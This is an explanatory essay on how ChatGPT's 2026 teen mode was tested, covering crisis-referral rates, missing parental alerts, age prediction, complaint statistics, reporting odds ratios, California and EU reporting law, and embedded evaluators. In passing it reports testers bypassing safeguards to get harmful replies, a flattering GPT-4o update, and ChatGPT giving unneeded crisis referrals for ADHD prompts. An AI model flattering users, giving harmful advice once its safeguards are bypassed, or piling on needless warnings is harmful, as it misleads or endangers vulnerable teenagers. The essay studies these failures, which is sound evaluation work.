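OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, detectors and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* promised stronger safety protections and more controls for parents. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious danger, such as suicidal thoughts.

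The advocacy group Common Sense Media had already spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch, its testers ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, bringing the total to more than 4,000 prompts. The group's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in October. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

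Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts.

| Share of responses that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
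| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The drop in hotline referrals is probably more than chance. Treating the two sets of responses as separate samples gives the drop a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points. The 3-point fall in responses with any resource could easily be chance. ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, which the Institute's summary emphasizes, but it had missed almost as many before.

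The Institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the teen mode from any change in the underlying model between July and September. It could have done so by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods, since adults would have received a new model but not the teen mode. It also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

Outside testers can't always tell which version of a product they are testing. Well into a scripted conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two responses, saying this was feedback on a new version. The Institute objects to making such a request during a crisis. If OpenAI was testing a new version on that account, some of the responses may have come from a version that most teenagers weren't using.

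ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play when testers asked for it openly, and it generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The clinical reviewers judged that much of its crisis advice was sound.

Other features activated but did not have the intended effect. When a tester asked ChatGPT to do a homework assignment, a reminder about its tutoring mode appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch, so a company that counted only reminders would have recorded the feature as a success.

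Some of the disagreement is about what a feature is for. The Institute counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave the tutoring mode during hours set by a parent. OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. Tests can't settle that disagreement, but they can show parents how the feature works.

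### The missing parental alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers who wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder from the first few messages. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert ever arrived. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour.

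OpenAI objected that newly linked accounts can't receive alerts right away. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate" (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). The Institute says OpenAI said the delay was about three hours and added it to a help page only after reviewing a draft of the findings. The testers then checked their accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by their conclusion.

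They didn't publish how many accounts were in each group. If all 13 accounts had been linked long enough, finding no alerts would put the 95% upper bound on the alert rate at about 21%. If only four had, the upper bound would be about 53%. The accounts also shared four scripts, so they provide less information than 13 unrelated teenagers would. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who linked accounts because of a crisis would have received no alerts for the first few hours, and the help page hadn't mentioned the delay.

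Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced alerts three hours and three days after the first message that signaled a crisis. After the launch, the other produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. Common Sense Media (2025) had found that alerts often took more than 24 hours. Four alerts from two accounts are too few to show that OpenAI fixed the delays, although alerts appeared to come faster after the launch.

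These results look very different depending on the denominator. On the account used before the launch, psychiatrists judged that 541 prompts called for a crisis resource, so two alerts is a rate of 0.4%. If we count accounts instead of prompts, both long-running accounts eventually triggered alerts and none of the new ones did. A parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, so a better measure would be the share of crises that led to a timely alert.

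The Institute thinks alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. The tests can't establish that, because the older accounts had also been linked for longer. The plans differed too, since the post-launch account that received alerts was paid and the new accounts were free. A tester could separate history from linking time by linking a new account, using it only for homework for a week, and then sending the same crisis messages.

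Age prediction is supposed to move teenagers out of the adult product even if they haven't given their real age. Testers checked this by sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about puberty and middle school and eventually saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved them to the teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a week can pass without the full protections, but not that the system would never have recognized these users.

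### What invented users can establish

A tester who writes the messages knows that the trigger occurred, while an analyst reading logs often has to guess. Scripted tests are therefore good evidence on the second and third of the five questions, whether the system recognized the trigger and whether the model then acted as intended. If a company says it alerts parents in a certain situation, and a tester creates that situation but no alert comes, the test shows without a control group that the company didn't keep its promise in that case.

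The script can also be longer than anything in a company's standard tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate scripted responses to a clear statement of distress but got much worse in long conversations, a decline that an evaluation using only single messages would have missed.

However, we would need to know how often real users write messages like the test prompts to learn how often a failure happens to them. In the Institute's tests after the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of responses to the prompts about suicide and self-harm for which the psychiatrists wanted a crisis resource, but in only 3% of responses to those about depression. If 80% of real crisis messages resembled the first group and 20% the second, the overall rate would be about 62%. With the shares reversed, it would be about 18%.

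A test made up mostly of crises also reveals little about wrong activations. The Institute did include 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that its experts thought needed no crisis resource, and ChatGPT offered one for 27 of the 30. The Institute warns that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them. Scripted tests with invented teenagers can't show whether that happens, or whether an alert leads to help or to a fight at home, so they can't answer the fourth question, whether anyone benefits.

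In the second test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also had researchers pose as children. In *Safety Not Found*, published in November 2026, the center judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when the researchers used simple methods to bypass the safeguards. The center also found that ChatGPT failed to alert parents almost every time a child appeared to be in crisis.

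The center had run a similar test in August 2025 and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working on the problem. The fall to 41% would be evidence of progress only if the center had used the same prompts and definition of harm both times.

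### How conflicting figures can all be true

The two outside groups seem to disagree. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT generally didn't help with self-harm, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that ChatGPT had recommended ways to self-harm. The groups may have sent ChatGPT different messages, or one may have counted responses as harmful that the other did not.

OpenAI's figures look better than either group's. It told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the test period, although the Institute found that hotline referrals had fallen. The number of referrals could rise even if the rate fell. Suppose teenagers sent 100,000 crisis messages in a summer month and ChatGPT named a hotline in response to 33,000 of them, or 33%. If they sent 200,000 in a month after school started and the rate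 was 23%, referrals would rise to 46,000. Unneeded referrals, like the ones for ADHD, would raise the number further.

The Institute's finding does not contradict the 65% fall in undesired responses that OpenAI reported in October 2025. A 65% fall from a rate of 74% would leave a rate of 26%. OpenAI's graders also used a different definition. A warm, medically correct reply that tells a teenager to talk to a parent might satisfy OpenAI's graders, but the Institute would count it as a missed referral if it named no hotline, professional or other medical resource.

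The center's 41% is far higher than the company's rates per 100,000 responses largely because the center counted only responses to its own test prompts, while the company counted responses across all traffic. If one in every 10,000 messages resembled the center's prompts and ChatGPT responded harmfully to 41% of those, the rate across all traffic would be 4.1 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm in an adult-dominated sample of GPT-5.4's traffic. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, so the similarity is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a company can accurately call a failure very rare even if it occurs in two in five responses to the messages where protection matters most.

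The groups' incentives also matter. Both campaign for stronger protections and can draw attention with alarming results, while OpenAI is selling the product. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it tests. The group let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave it no say over the findings. Publishing the prompts, responses and ratings would let others judge the findings without trusting either side, though some prompts might be unsafe to publish.

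### Complaints and lawsuits

Complaints can reveal harm that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's A/B test favored its flattering GPT-4o update, but users exposed the problem within days. Users also complained about Claude in August 2025 before Anthropic's own evaluations had found the faults.

User reports help only if someone reads them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT's channel for reporting responses. With only 20 reports, the true response rate could be as high as 25%. OpenAI might also have used some of the reports without replying, but the senders had no way to know.

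Nobody can turn a count of complaints into a rate without knowing how many people had the same experience but didn't complain. The count also depends on who knows how to complain, and it often rises after a news story. Even official reports can count the same case more than once. In its figures for the first half of 2025, OpenAI notes that it may send several reports about one user or one piece of content to the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, and that the total includes supplemental reports.

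Lawsuits contain much more detail. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen against OpenAI over delusions, self-harm or suicide. A court can order a company to hand over full conversations and internal messages, which may show what the system detected and what staff knew. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot helped, because they have no reason to sue.

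A death after a conversation with a chatbot also doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to it. OpenAI estimates that in October 2025, more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A transcript can still show that the chatbot acted badly, which is reason enough to fix it.

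These kinds of evidence aren't always independent. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate says its earlier research is helping the state's case. Treating the research and the lawsuit as separate findings might count the same test twice.

### What drug regulators do with reports

Drug regulators have the same problem. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, but the regulator doesn't know how many cases go unreported and often has only a rough idea of how many people took the drug. Disproportionality analysis works around this by asking whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

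ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here a is the number of reports of the harm for one drug, b is the number of other reports for that drug, and c and d are the same numbers for all other drugs.

Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots in the same way. For competing chatbots, it has 200 reports of self-harm and 9,800 reports of other problems. The table shows three possible results for chatbot A.

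| | Self-harm reports | Other reports | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 940 | 3.1 |
| Publicity doubles the reporting of self-harm | 120 | 940 | 6.3 |
| A faulty update doubles the other complaints | 60 | 1,880 | 1.6 |

The method doesn't require knowing how many users a chatbot has. Twice as many users would double both kinds of reports, so the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if chatbot A's users were more inclined to complain about everything. A ratio of 3.1 would therefore be a good reason to investigate.

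The actual rate of self-harm is the same in all three rows, but compared with the starting point, publicity makes the chatbot look twice as dangerous and the faulty update makes it look half as dangerous. A larger database would reduce chance errors but not the bias from who chooses to report. The ratio also can't be converted into the number of people harmed, and it provides no evidence of benefit, because nobody reports a crisis that a feature prevented.

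Regulators therefore treat an unusual ratio or cluster of reports as a lead. In 1999, US health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after receiving 15 reports of a type of bowel obstruction in infants. The reports were enough to justify a pause, but measuring the risk required a baseline. Later studies with comparison groups confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

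An AI company could use complaints in the same way. If reports of abruptly ended conversations suddenly made up a larger share of complaints after an update, the company could have graders check a random sample of ended conversations. To connect a cluster of reports with a release, it would need to code complaints consistently and record the date, model version and product for each one.

### What the law requires

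California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

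From July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for responding to suicidal ideation. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The reports can't include personal information about users, and the office must publish data from them.

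A referral count shows that an operator's system is making referrals, but not whether they help people. Like a flag count, it includes false alarms as well as real cases, so an operator that made its detector more accurate could report fewer referrals while reaching just as many people in crisis. The law doesn't require operators to report how many cases they missed, how many referrals were warranted or whether anyone contacted the service.

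OpenAI's voluntary figures have a similar weakness. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. With more than a billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every five million people. That rate could reflect careful restraint or many missed threats, and the count can't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

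OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, which includes the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI says the report will address violence prevention, other community safety issues and how effective its safeguards are, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). To support a claim of effectiveness, the report would need to give starting rates, definitions and sample sizes, which OpenAI left out of its October 2025 live-traffic figures.

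The company is also adding a feature that ends chats in which someone fixates on violence, and it may pause an account after ending several of its chats this way. If the first report shows how often this happens, readers will also want to know how many chats the feature ended by mistake and how many people continued elsewhere.

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health that an AI system directly or indirectly caused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on August 2, 2026.

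Under the Act's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a company must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The code also calls for monitoring after release, with methods such as user feedback and access for independent evaluators. The Act's separate monitoring rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, usually won't apply to a general chatbot. In 2026, the EU moved to postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems.

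A company can report only the incidents it learns about. If a person dies after closing the app, the company may not find out until the family contacts it or sues. The reports also go to regulators, not the public. Like reports of drug side effects, they can prompt an investigation but can't show whether a feature lowered the overall rate of harm.

Regulators can demand information that companies wouldn't otherwise collect or disclose. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot companies, including Character.AI, asking specific questions about how they protected children. A regulator could similarly ask for a detector's error rates and the number of conversations it covered. Those figures would be more useful than a referral count, if the company had measured them.

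### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

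In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, OpenAI says that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Each works within an agreed scope in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

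With this access, evaluators could check much more than outside testers can. For a claim like the 65% fall in undesired responses, they could ask for the starting rate, the sampling method and the grader's instructions, then rerun the grader on the same conversations. They could also find out whether the company had measured several outcomes and published only the favorable ones. The outside groups that studied Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights couldn't make these checks because they received only summaries and counts.

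The evaluators may not check features like parental alerts. The announced arrangements focus on whether models are aligned and whether the companies can monitor them, and neither commits anyone to evaluating a crisis feature. METR's expertise is in testing AI systems, so it would need help from clinicians to judge conversations with teenagers. Privacy rules may also prevent evaluators from reading the relevant messages. If a company released a feature to everyone without keeping a holdout, even an evaluator with full access couldn't reconstruct a control group.

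AI labs could still settle disputes that outsiders can't, such as the one over parental alerts. OpenAI's logs may show when each of the Institute's test accounts finished linking, whether the detector flagged the messages, and what happened to each flag. If the detector flagged the messages and the alerts failed only because linking was incomplete, OpenAI would need to fix the delay or warn parents more clearly. If fully linked accounts produced no flags, it would need to improve the detector.
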